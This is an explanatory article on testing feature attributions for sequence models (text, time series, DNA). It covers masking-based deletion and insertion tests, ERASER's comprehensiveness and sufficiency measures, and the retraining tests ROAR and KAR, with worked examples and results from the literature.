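# Testing Feature Attributions on Sequence Data by Masking Inputs, Retraining and Measuring the Area Under the Accuracy Curve

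## What is a feature attribution, and why test one by masking the input?

A feature attribution scores each part of a model's input by how much it contributed to one prediction. Engineers use attributions to find out what a model has learned from its training data, and doctors can use them to check which part of a scan a diagnosis is based on. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing the scores. These methods often give different scores for the same prediction, so users need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. A common test is to hide, or mask, the parts of the input with the highest scores, run the model again and measure how much its output changes.

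A sequence classifier takes an ordered list of positions and returns a score for each of several classes. In a film review, the positions are words and the classes might be "positive" and "negative". In a time series, the positions are time steps, such as readings from a heart monitor, and the classes might be "normal rhythm" and "abnormal rhythm". In DNA, the positions are the letters A, C, G and T, and the classes might be "binds a certain protein" and "does not bind it". The network receives each position as one or more numbers. A word often becomes a few hundred numbers (its embedding), a time step has one number per sensor, and a DNA letter usually becomes four numbers, with a 1 marking which letter is present and 0s elsewhere. Many attribution methods score each number separately, so the researcher has to combine the scores, for instance by adding them up, to get one score per position.

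### Scores for one sentence

Suppose a classifier reads "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and gives it a probability of 0.93 of being positive. An attribution for the class "positive" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

A word with a positive score pushed the prediction towards "positive", and a word with a negative score pushed it the other way. Sorting the words from highest to lowest score gives the ranking: superb, but, acting, plot, is, The, the, drags. A masking test uses only this order, so the result is the same whether "superb" scored 0.64 or 0.14, as long as it stays on top.

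The word "drags" comes last, although it plainly matters. If the researcher had ranked the words by absolute size, it would have come second. Some methods return only positive numbers, so they cannot distinguish evidence against the class from evidence for it.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when one input value changes slightly. It can fail even in very simple cases. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the method gives the network's only input no credit.

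Input times gradient multiplies each gradient by the input value, which in a linear model gives exactly what each input adds to the score. The drawback is that an input with a value of 0 always gets an attribution of 0.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

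The baseline is an input that represents the absence of signal. For text, they recommend setting every word embedding to zero. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line approximates the integral. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the output for the input minus the output for the baseline. The invented scores above add up to 0.55, so they could come from integrated gradients if the classifier gave the baseline a probability of 0.38.

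*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) is meant to reduce the noise in gradients. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results.

Many text models contain an attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the positions, and people read the weights as importance scores. These scores require no extra computation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that in a recurrent network with attention, a word can also influence the output through the network's memory, which the weights don't reflect.

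Shapley-based scores come from game theory. Features are added one at a time, starting from none, and a feature's score is the change in the output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that several existing methods approximate such scores. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the input, so practical versions rely on sampling or other shortcuts.

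### No answer key

Outside artificial data, where a researcher has planted the evidence, nobody knows the correct attribution to check against, and there may not be a single correct one. One example is the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ half each, because whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

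The choice of baseline has a similar effect within one method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the example of the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally when the baseline is $(0,0)$ and gives all of it to $x_2$ when the baseline is $(1,0)$. Both answers are right because each compares the input with a different baseline. The disagreement is large on real models. The paper cites a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

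For years, people usually judged attributions by eye. Smilkov and colleagues wrote that there was no ground truth for a quantitative evaluation, so they inspected the maps for 200 images and judged whether the highlights sat on the object. This approach can reject a correct attribution when the model itself is at fault. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to predict what kind of answer a question calls for, and integrated gradients marked the name "charles" as evidence for a yes/no question. A person using common sense would rate that attribution poorly, but it would be correct if the network really did rely on the name.

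In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its prediction. Most later work uses this distinction. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Their objection extends to comparing attributions with words that annotators have marked as evidence, because those markings record what the model *should* have used.

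Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it works.

Methods also rank differently on the two properties when these are measured. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. They scored words by attention, by gradient and by LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on perturbed copies of the input. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human markings, scoring 0.417 on their agreement measure, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores. When they removed the top-ranked words, the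 probability of the predicted class fell by an average of 0.187 with LIME's ranking, 0.129 with attention's and 0.058 with a random one. Attention did worse than both LIME and gradient on this second measure on all seven datasets. These results can prove attention unfaithful only if one already trusts the removal test, but they do show that agreement with people cannot substitute for that test.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it will always fail on some input, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees.

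### Taking the evidence away

Masking tests evaluate an attribution using the model's output instead of human judgment. If a position mattered to the prediction, hiding it should change the output more than hiding a position picked at random.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) generalized the idea in work on images. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* extended an earlier procedure that flipped single black-or-white pixels. They divided each picture into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attribution, and overwrote them with random values, starting with the most relevant. After each step they recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted. They did this for the first 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and repeated the test with random orderings for comparison.

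Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which some of the same researchers had developed, performed best. It starts from the class score and distributes it back through the network layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution. With the same network, gradient scores did worse than random on one dataset and, at least for the first steps, clearly better than random on another. Samek and colleagues thought this was because the first dataset lay outside the data on which the network had been trained. So from the start, the test results depended on more than the attribution method.

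Within a year, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They trained a network to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics and "deleted" words by setting their embeddings to zero. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words and tracked accuracy instead of the class score. For posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the words with the highest attribution scores first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with the squared gradient, and slowest with random deletion.

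They also ran the test in reverse on posts that the network had got wrong, computing scores for the true topic and deleting the lowest-scoring words first to see whether accuracy would rise. It rose steeply with LRP, but with the squared gradient it rose less than with random deletion. Squaring removes the sign, so the lowest squared gradients belong to words that hardly matter, whereas the lowest LRP scores belong to words that count against the true topic, such as "drags" in the example sentence.

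The result also held for a recurrent network. *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) repeated both experiments on 1,849 sentences from film reviews, deleting up to five words from each. LRP again performed best, and the squared gradient again did worse than random in the backwards test.

The current names for these tests, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also used images. The deletion test blanks out pixels, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of the class as it falls. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order, plotting the probability as it rises. A smaller area under the curve is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion. On one standard network, RISE did better than the gradient-based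 method Grad-CAM on both tests, with 0.108 against 0.123 on deletion and 0.727 against 0.677 on insertion. These results call for some caution because RISE scores a pixel by averaging the model's output over random masks that leave the pixel visible, which is close to what the insertion test measures.

Both tests need little change to work on sequences. *TimeREISE* (2022) applies them to time series, starting the insertion test from a series of only mean values.

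Sundararajan and colleagues raised an objection to masking tests in 2017. A picture with random squares in it, or a sentence with missing words, is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may drop because the input is strange rather than because the evidence is gone. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of a bad attribution, a bad model and an unnatural input, so they turned to axioms instead. Others kept the masking test but retrained the model on masked inputs.

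### Necessary or sufficient?

Deletion and insertion measure different things. Deletion measures whether the top positions are necessary, by checking if the prediction collapses without them. Insertion measures whether those positions alone are sufficient to support the prediction.

DeYoung and colleagues turned the two questions into formulas. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input $x$, and $r$ for the top-ranked words. Then

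$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without those words and $m(r)$ is the output on those words alone. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, a little confusingly, *low* sufficiency. In the example sentence, suppose the probability of "positive" falls from 0.93 to 0.41 when "superb" goes and stands at 0.90 when only "superb" remains. Comprehensiveness is then 0.52 and sufficiency 0.03, and the word passes on both counts.

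A word is often necessary or sufficient for a prediction, but not both. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, use the text "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" changes little, because "liked" also expresses a positive opinion. "Great" is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and an attribution that ranks it first will look poor at the first step of a deletion test even though the ranking is reasonable. In the phrase "not bad", each word is necessary but not sufficient, because neither conveys the meaning without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trace such cases to an assumption behind these tests, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They report that the assumption is common practice but do not endorse it.

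The deletion test starts from the real input and the insertion test from an artificial one, which is why *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion on images. This advantage applies mainly to the early steps, since a deletion test that runs to the end also finishes on a fully masked input. The same paper found that attributions with scores spread widely over the image did better on insertion. *TimeREISE* also found that the ranking of methods changed between the tests, but there the noisy, spiky scores from gradient methods did better on insertion.

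## How is a masking test run on a sequence, step by step?

The simplest masking test leaves the trained model as it is and changes only the inputs:

1. Run the model on each full example and note the class it predicts. Compute the attribution scores for that class.
2. Rank the positions within each example by score. The ranking then stays fixed for the rest of the test.
3. Choose the fractions to mask, for instance 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%.
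4. At each fraction, overwrite the top-ranked positions with the replacement value: a mask token in text, zero or the mean in a time series, or the letter N (an unknown base) in DNA.
5. Run the same model on the masked example and record its output for the class from step 1, even if the model now prefers another class.
6. Average the outputs over all examples at each fraction. Each average is one point on the curve.
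7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with random rankings and compare the curves.

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran such a test on models that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. They replaced letters with N in order of importance and tracked the predicted probability. In their examples, the curves for different attribution methods diverged within the first 20 to 50 masked letters. Steps of 10% can therefore be too coarse. In a 512-letter window, the first step would mask 51 letters and skip the most informative part of the curve.

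### One sentence in both orders

The earlier example sentence has ten tokens, counting punctuation: "The plot drags, but the acting is superb." Suppose the comma and the full stop score 0.00, like the second "the", the other scores are unchanged, and the classifier gives a fully masked sentence a 0.38 probability of being positive. The table shows what a test might record (the numbers are again invented).

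| Tokens masked | Highest first: newly masked | P(positive) | Lowest first: newly masked | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.93 | – | 0.93 |
| 1 | superb | 0.41 | drags | 0.97 |
| 2 | but | 0.34 | full stop | 0.97 |
| 3 | acting | 0.29 | the | 0.97 |
| 4 | plot | 0.27 | comma | 0.97 |
| 5 | is | 0.26 | The | 0.97 |
| 6 | The | 0.26 | is | 0.96 |
| 7 | comma | 0.25 | plot | 0.96 |
| 8 | the | 0.25 | acting | 0.94 |
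| 9 | full stop | 0.24 | but | 0.90 |
| 10 | drags | 0.38 | superb | 0.38 |

In the deletion test, the words with the highest attribution scores are masked first. Most of the drop in probability comes at the first step. The probability rises again at the last step because that step masks "drags", the only word still visible. When the lowest-scoring words are masked first, the probability stays at 0.90 or above until "superb" is masked.

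Read from the bottom up, the last column shows the insertion test, which starts from a fully masked sentence and restores "superb", then "but", and so on. Inserting the highest-ranked tokens first produces the same masked sentences as deleting the lowest-ranked first. The German research centre DFKI notes this equivalence in its catalogue of evaluation methods. Some papers describe the test as adding positions, and others as removing them.

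Three tokens tie at 0.00. Their order hardly matters here, but it can when a method assigns exactly zero to much of a long input. Software that breaks ties by position then masks those tokens from left to right. If the evidence tends to come early in the text, the method's result improves because of the sorting order, not because of its attributions. Breaking ties at random avoids this.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

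In the ERASER benchmark, comprehensiveness corresponds to the drop at a point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency corresponds to the shortfall at a point on the insertion curve.

To avoid relying on a single fraction, DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. Write $B$ for this set of percentages and $r_q$ for the top $q$% of tokens. With $m$ as before,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[m(x)-m(x\setminus r_q)\big]$$

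$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q\in B}\big[m(x)-m(r_q)\big]$$

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) uses this form. The original formula has a sixth term, for an empty selection, and divides by six. For comprehensiveness, the extra term is zero, so the same ranking scores one sixth lower under the original formula.

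Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident after its supposedly important words were removed. Negative sufficiency means it was more confident with the selected words alone than with the whole text. DeYoung and colleagues reported an average sufficiency of −0.079 for LIME's rankings on a reading-comprehension dataset.

On short inputs, the scores depend on how the software rounds. One per cent of ten tokens is a tenth of a token, and five per cent is half a token. If the software rounds both up to one token, the example sentence has a comprehensiveness of 0.56 and a sufficiency of 0.01. If it rounds both down to zero, the same model and ranking give 0.36 and 0.22. The same problem arises in an ERASER dataset whose texts average 16 tokens, where the two smallest selections both come to less than one token. In another ERASER dataset, the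 texts average 4,761 tokens and the smallest selection is about 48.

Masking one token at a time avoids the rounding but requires one run of the model per token. Chan and colleagues put this at 193 runs for an average film review, versus five for comprehensiveness. Madsen and colleagues, whose version of the test also retrains the model, compared steps of 10% with steps of one token and reached the same conclusions with both, although the curves differed.

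### Probability, flipped predictions or accuracy

The output in step 5 can be the probability of the original class, as above. Some researchers instead count how often the predicted class flips, or measure accuracy against the true labels.

Probability is the most sensitive of these measures because it can fall from 0.93 to 0.60 while the prediction stays "positive". A flip occurs only when the probability crosses the boundary between classes. Accuracy also changes only at that boundary, but it includes examples that the model got wrong at the start, and masking can correct some of those predictions.

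Chan and colleagues tested how often each measure ranks a real attribution above a random one. For each model and dataset, they made 8,000 pairs, each with one attribution from a real method and one made of random scores. With BERT, a widely used text model, comprehensiveness ranked the real one higher in 77% of pairs and sufficiency in 74%. The fraction of tokens that must be removed before the prediction flips did so in 68%. Checking only whether removing the top token flips the prediction did so in 8%, mostly because neither attribution's top token was enough to cause a flip.

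The comparison assumes that real attributions are more faithful than random ones. It may also slightly favour probability-based measures, because two of the methods in the pool, LIME and word omission, compute their scores by removing words and recording the change in probability.

Another weakness of flips is that they depend on which class the model predicts when the whole input is masked. The invented classifier labels a fully masked sentence negative, so every positive review eventually flips, while a negative review may never flip, even if the ranking is good.

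Counting flips can also change whether a high or a low score is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) masks language-model inputs in steps of 5% and plots the rate of flips, so a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one for insertion, the opposite of the rule for probabilities. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) redefines sufficiency as how often the prediction stays the same when only the top positions remain, so higher sufficiency is better, unlike in ERASER, where lower is better.

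### What counts as a position?

Text models often split a word into several tokens. If "superb" becomes "super" and "b", masking only the second piece leaves "super" in the input as evidence. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, studied models that detect dementia from speech transcripts and found fragments such as "ing" and "tin" among the tokens with the highest Shapley-based scores. To test whole words, a researcher can add up the scores of the pieces and mask them together. Longer segments such as phrases can be handled the same way, which keeps "not bad" together but makes the ranking coarser.

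The unit of masking also has to suit the model's tokens. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, tested this on DNABERT-2, which groups common runs of DNA letters into single tokens. A window of 512 letters took about 112 tokens. Replacing 50 letters with N raised the count to 186, and replacing 300 raised it to 446, because each N broke up a group. The test therefore measured both the loss of evidence and a change in how the model divided the sequence. HyenaDNA, which reads one letter at a time, stayed at 513 tokens throughout, so the two models' deletion curves are not comparable. Han and Kim cite a remedy from other researchers, which is to mask whole tokens in DNABERT-2 and single letters in HyenaDNA while keeping the number of masked letters equal.

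A time series with several channels is a table with one row per time step and one column per channel. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) gives every cell its own score. A tester can mask single cells, or add up the scores in each row and mask whole time steps. With 12 sensors and 1,000 time steps, masking 10% of the data means masking 1,200 scattered cells or 100 whole time steps. Masking cells can show which sensor mattered but leaves the other sensors' readings from the same time step, while masking rows removes all of those readings but can't show which sensor mattered. The paper also describes a trading model that recommends selling just after a price peak, which it can recognise only from three consecutive prices. For such a model, a segment of three steps is a more natural unit to mask than a single step.

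The ranking should exclude padding, the filler tokens usually added to short texts in a batch to bring them up to a common length. If a random ranking can select padding, it wastes many of its masks, and almost any attribution will beat it. The count used to calculate the masked fraction should also exclude padding, because 10% of 512 positions is 51, enough to cover a 20-word sentence completely.

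Madsen and colleagues leave the tokens that mark the start and end of a text out of the ranking, because the attention layer in one of their models doesn't score them and every method should rank the same positions. In tasks with two texts, they rank and mask only the first. The second stays visible, so the model can do better than guessing even when the first is fully masked. *XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty about multiple-choice questions, also excludes punctuation and formatting labels. Its random comparisons draw from the same eligible tokens as the ranking.

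### Masking a token or cutting it out

A masking test can also delete tokens from the sequence, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) does. Deletion leaves no strange symbols in the text, but it shortens the text and moves every later token forward. Madsen and colleagues use a mask token instead because a text's length can help a model predict the label. In a time series, deleting a step joins two moments that were not adjacent.

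Other techniques hide a token without shortening the input. *XU-RS* sets the token's embedding to zero. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in place but stops every position from attending to it, because removing it would shift the positions and require splitting the text into tokens again. The model's response to these substitutes can distort the curve, which is a separate problem.

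### Signed scores or magnitudes

If the words are ranked by magnitude, "drags" is masked second, after "superb". Masking it might raise the probability from 0.41 to 0.60. This rise makes the ranking look worse on a deletion curve, although both words matter.

The effect was large in the dementia models. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ranked tokens by integrated gradients and masked the top 20%. In a standard BERT classifier, masking by signed score lowered the probability of dementia by 0.014 on average, less than the variation between training runs. Masking by magnitude raised it by 0.132. They measured the probability of dementia for every transcript, but half of the 48 speakers were healthy, so many of the scores largest in magnitude probably belonged to words that lowered that probability. Measuring the probability of each transcript's predicted class instead should reduce the problem.

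For a test that tracks one class, the signed ranking works better because the positions that should lower the probability when masked come first. Ranking by magnitude is better for finding which positions affect the output in either direction, but then the test should measure the absolute change. Zhou and colleagues take absolute values of their DNA scores.

### A DNA curve without a random ranking

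In *AttnGen*, Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi (2026) ran a deletion test on a network that classifies 200-letter DNA sequences as human or worm. They ranked the letters by the length of each letter's gradient vector, masked the highest-ranked first and measured accuracy on 3,000 sequences.

| Letters masked | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 96.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 77.7 | 72.2 | 60.1 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

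Masking the first ten letters lowers accuracy by 14.5 percentage points, and masking the next fifteen lowers it by less than five more, as expected from a good ranking. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, because with 3,000 sequences the standard error at ten masked letters is about 0.7 points. Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi report a much larger standard deviation, 38 points. Each sequence is classified either rightly or wrongly, and the spread of such outcomes always grows as accuracy approaches 50%. The growth in standard deviation along the curve therefore need not be a sign, as they take it to be, that sequences differ in where their evidence lies.

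Shabani Nia and Karkehabadi name random and low-importance masking as the proper comparisons, but they give numbers only for the high-gradient order. The random curve is needed to tell how much of the accuracy drop is due to the ranking. If masking ten random letters left accuracy at 95%, the ranking would account for about 12.6 of the 14.5 points lost. If random masking brought accuracy down to 83%, the ranking would account for almost none, because any ten masks would do similar damage. The final fall to 50% doesn't help judge the ranking, because it happens with any masking order. Fully masked sequences are all identical, so the network gives them all the same answer and is right half the time.

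A fair random curve needs the same number of masks, the same replacement value and the same eligible positions as the attribution curve, and it should average over several draws. DeYoung and colleagues used ten random runs, and *XU-RS* draws 20 random tokens for each question. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each method's score by the random score, so a ratio above 1 beats chance. Subtracting the random score is safer, because the ratio is unreliable when the random score is close to zero, as it was for comprehensiveness on one ERASER dataset (0.000, against 0.028 for LIME).

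The placement of the masks may also matter. The first layer of the AttnGen network reads eight letters at a time. Ten adjacent masks touch 17 of these eight-letter windows, but ten scattered masks can touch up to 80. If the high-gradient letters sit close together, random masks could do more damage because they are spread out. Masking random blocks of the same lengths would be a useful second baseline.

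Random masking sometimes lowers the prediction more than masking in attribution order. Han and Kim compared random masking with integrated gradients on DNA models for five proteins. For four of them, the attribution order lowered the prediction clearly more than the random order, by between 1.0 and 2.3 standard deviations. For the fifth, CTCF, the first step lowered the prediction from 0.676 to 0.555 with the attribution order and to 0.401 with the random one. The CTCF model gave a fully masked sequence a score of 0.596, which still counts as "binds". Han and Kim therefore want researchers to report the output for a fully masked input before showing any curve, a check that takes one run of the model.

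## Why retrain the model on masked inputs, and what does that measure?

When a model's accuracy falls on masked inputs, the masks may have removed information needed for the prediction, or the inputs may be too different from the model's training data, as Sundararajan and colleagues objected. Researchers call this difference distribution shift.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect of this shift can be. They used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ResNet-50, a standard image network. The network classified 76.68% of complete photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on photographs masked in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining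 tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for 63.53% accuracy, so at least 63 of the 76 percentage points the original network lost were due to the shift.

They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only to a model that has learned to treat it that way, so they retrain the model on masked inputs.

### The two retraining tests

Remove and retrain (ROAR) works as follows:

1. Train a model on the original data.
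2. Use it to compute attribution scores for every training example and every test example, usually for the class it predicts, and rank the positions in each.
3. Choose a fraction, say 30%, and overwrite the top-ranked 30% of positions in every example of both sets. Leave the labels as they are.
4. Train a new model with the same architecture on the masked training set, starting from fresh random weights.
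5. Measure the new model's accuracy on the masked test set.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with several random seeds and average the results.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other fractions, and the whole procedure for each attribution method and for a random ranking.

Keep and retrain (KAR) differs only in step 3, where the researcher overwrites everything except the top-ranked fraction. A good attribution should give low accuracy in ROAR, because the evidence has been overwritten, and high accuracy in KAR, because the evidence has been kept.

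The original model only supplies the rankings. From step 4 onwards, the test uses a different model, and most of the disagreement about the test comes from this switch.

The procedure needs little change for text. Madsen and colleagues mask the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of tokens, retrain at each level and compare the result with random masking. In the example sentence from earlier, the first step would mask "superb", along with the strongest word in every other review. The new model then learns from what remains, such as "The plot drags, but the acting is". It may well learn that "but the acting is" usually comes before praise.

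### The cost of retraining

Comparing six attribution methods and a random ranking at nine fractions, with five seeds each, takes 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 trainings. At one hour per training, a single processor would need 13 days. Adding KAR takes only 270 more trainings, because keeping a random 10% is the same as removing a random 90%, so the random results can be reused for KAR.

Hooker and colleagues compared 18 rankings at five fractions, for both tests, on three image collections. This produced 540 masked datasets, and they trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Computing the attributions also takes a lot of computation, because retraining requires scores for the whole training set. One of their methods averages integrated gradients over 15 noisy copies of each picture, with 25 points on the line for each copy, so it needs 375 gradients per picture, or about 480 million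 for ImageNet's training set.

Few others have worked at that scale. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, instead of ImageNet because of the number of retraining sessions. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) did the same. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) retrained for only two of the methods it compares. Retraining is manageable for a small text or DNA classifier that trains in minutes, but nobody can repeat the original training of a large pretrained model hundreds of times.

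### Worse than random

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a\,z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

The number $z$ determines the label. Only the first four entries of the vector $a$ are nonzero, so $z$ affects only the first four features. A shared disturbance $\eta$ affects all sixteen features through the vector $d$, and $\epsilon$ adds separate noise to each.

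Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and tested the worst ranking they could construct, which puts the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all twelve features, 75% of the total, had been removed, and then fell. They took this as evidence that only the test with retraining detects a bad ranking.

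They then used photographs from ImageNet, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes). The three basic methods they tested were the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. They also combined each method with SmoothGrad, which averages scores over noisy copies of the input, and with two variants of SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. For comparison they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the model.

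The table shows some of their accuracies in per cent. The last two methods are based on the plain gradient. With unmasked images, accuracy was 76.7% on ImageNet and 66.7% on Birdsnap.

| Ranking | ImageNet, top 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Edge filter | 65.9 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 |
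| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 | 56.1 | 57.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 71.0 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 | 12.4 | 55.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 | 9.2 | 55.0 |

In the "removed" columns, where lower is better, all three basic methods do worse than random. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that integrated gradients ranks highest leaves accuracy 22 points higher than removing a random 90%. Hooker and colleagues write that the basic methods did worse than random at every fraction, although in their figures guided backpropagation slightly beats random on all three collections when 10% is removed. Plain SmoothGrad made the results worse for the gradient and integrated gradients. It improved guided backpropagation, but the combination still did worse than random with 90% of the pixels removed. SmoothGrad-Squared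 and VarGrad did far better than random in every case. Without retraining, the basic methods had all seemed to work, because accuracy fell steeply whichever pixels were removed.

Other papers have also found that the basic methods do poorly. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that on CIFAR-10 accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients were removed. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random on each of three small image collections. They blame the way ROAR handles negative scores.

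Hooker and colleagues called KAR a far weaker discriminator than ROAR because its accuracies fell in a narrow range. The range is narrow when much of the image remains. With half of the pixels kept, all the attribution methods on ImageNet score between about 71% and 73%. With only a tenth kept, though, integrated gradients beats random by 25 points on Birdsnap. On ImageNet, KAR ranks the five attribution methods in exactly the reverse of ROAR's order, and VarGrad, the best under ROAR, does ten points worse than random under KAR.

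Cai and colleagues dispute the verdict on KAR. They argue that ROAR seemed to discriminate better only because Hooker and colleagues had mixed signed scores with squared ones. In their own experiment on handwritten digits, KAR clearly separated the methods: with 10% of the pixels kept, accuracy was 78.6% for random, 94.4% for the gradient, 97.3% for SmoothGrad and 99.0% for integrated gradients. They also argue that KAR is supported by integrated gradients coming first, as its theory predicts. This is weak support, because the test is meant to check whether that theory holds.

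### A different model

An attribution is supposed to describe one trained model, but ROAR measures the accuracy of other models trained on other data. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the benchmark, raised this problem and asked what would happen if a model relied on a decoy, such as marks in the corner of a picture that happen to match the label.

The same thing can happen with text. Suppose many film reviews end with a rating such as "8/10", and a classifier has learned to use only the rating. A faithful attribution ranks the rating as most important. When ROAR masks it and retrains, the new model learns to use words like "superb" instead, so accuracy hardly changes and the faithful attribution scores poorly. A second attribution that wrongly gives credit to both the rating and "superb" would score better, because masking both leaves the new model with less information.

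Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, describe the problem as a confusion between two kinds of attribution. Model-centric attributions identify the inputs a particular model uses, while data-centric attributions identify the inputs that are informative about the label, regardless of how any model uses them. They argue that ROAR can assess only data-centric attributions, so they left it out of their benchmark. *GANMEX* (2020), which does use ROAR, likewise describes it as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

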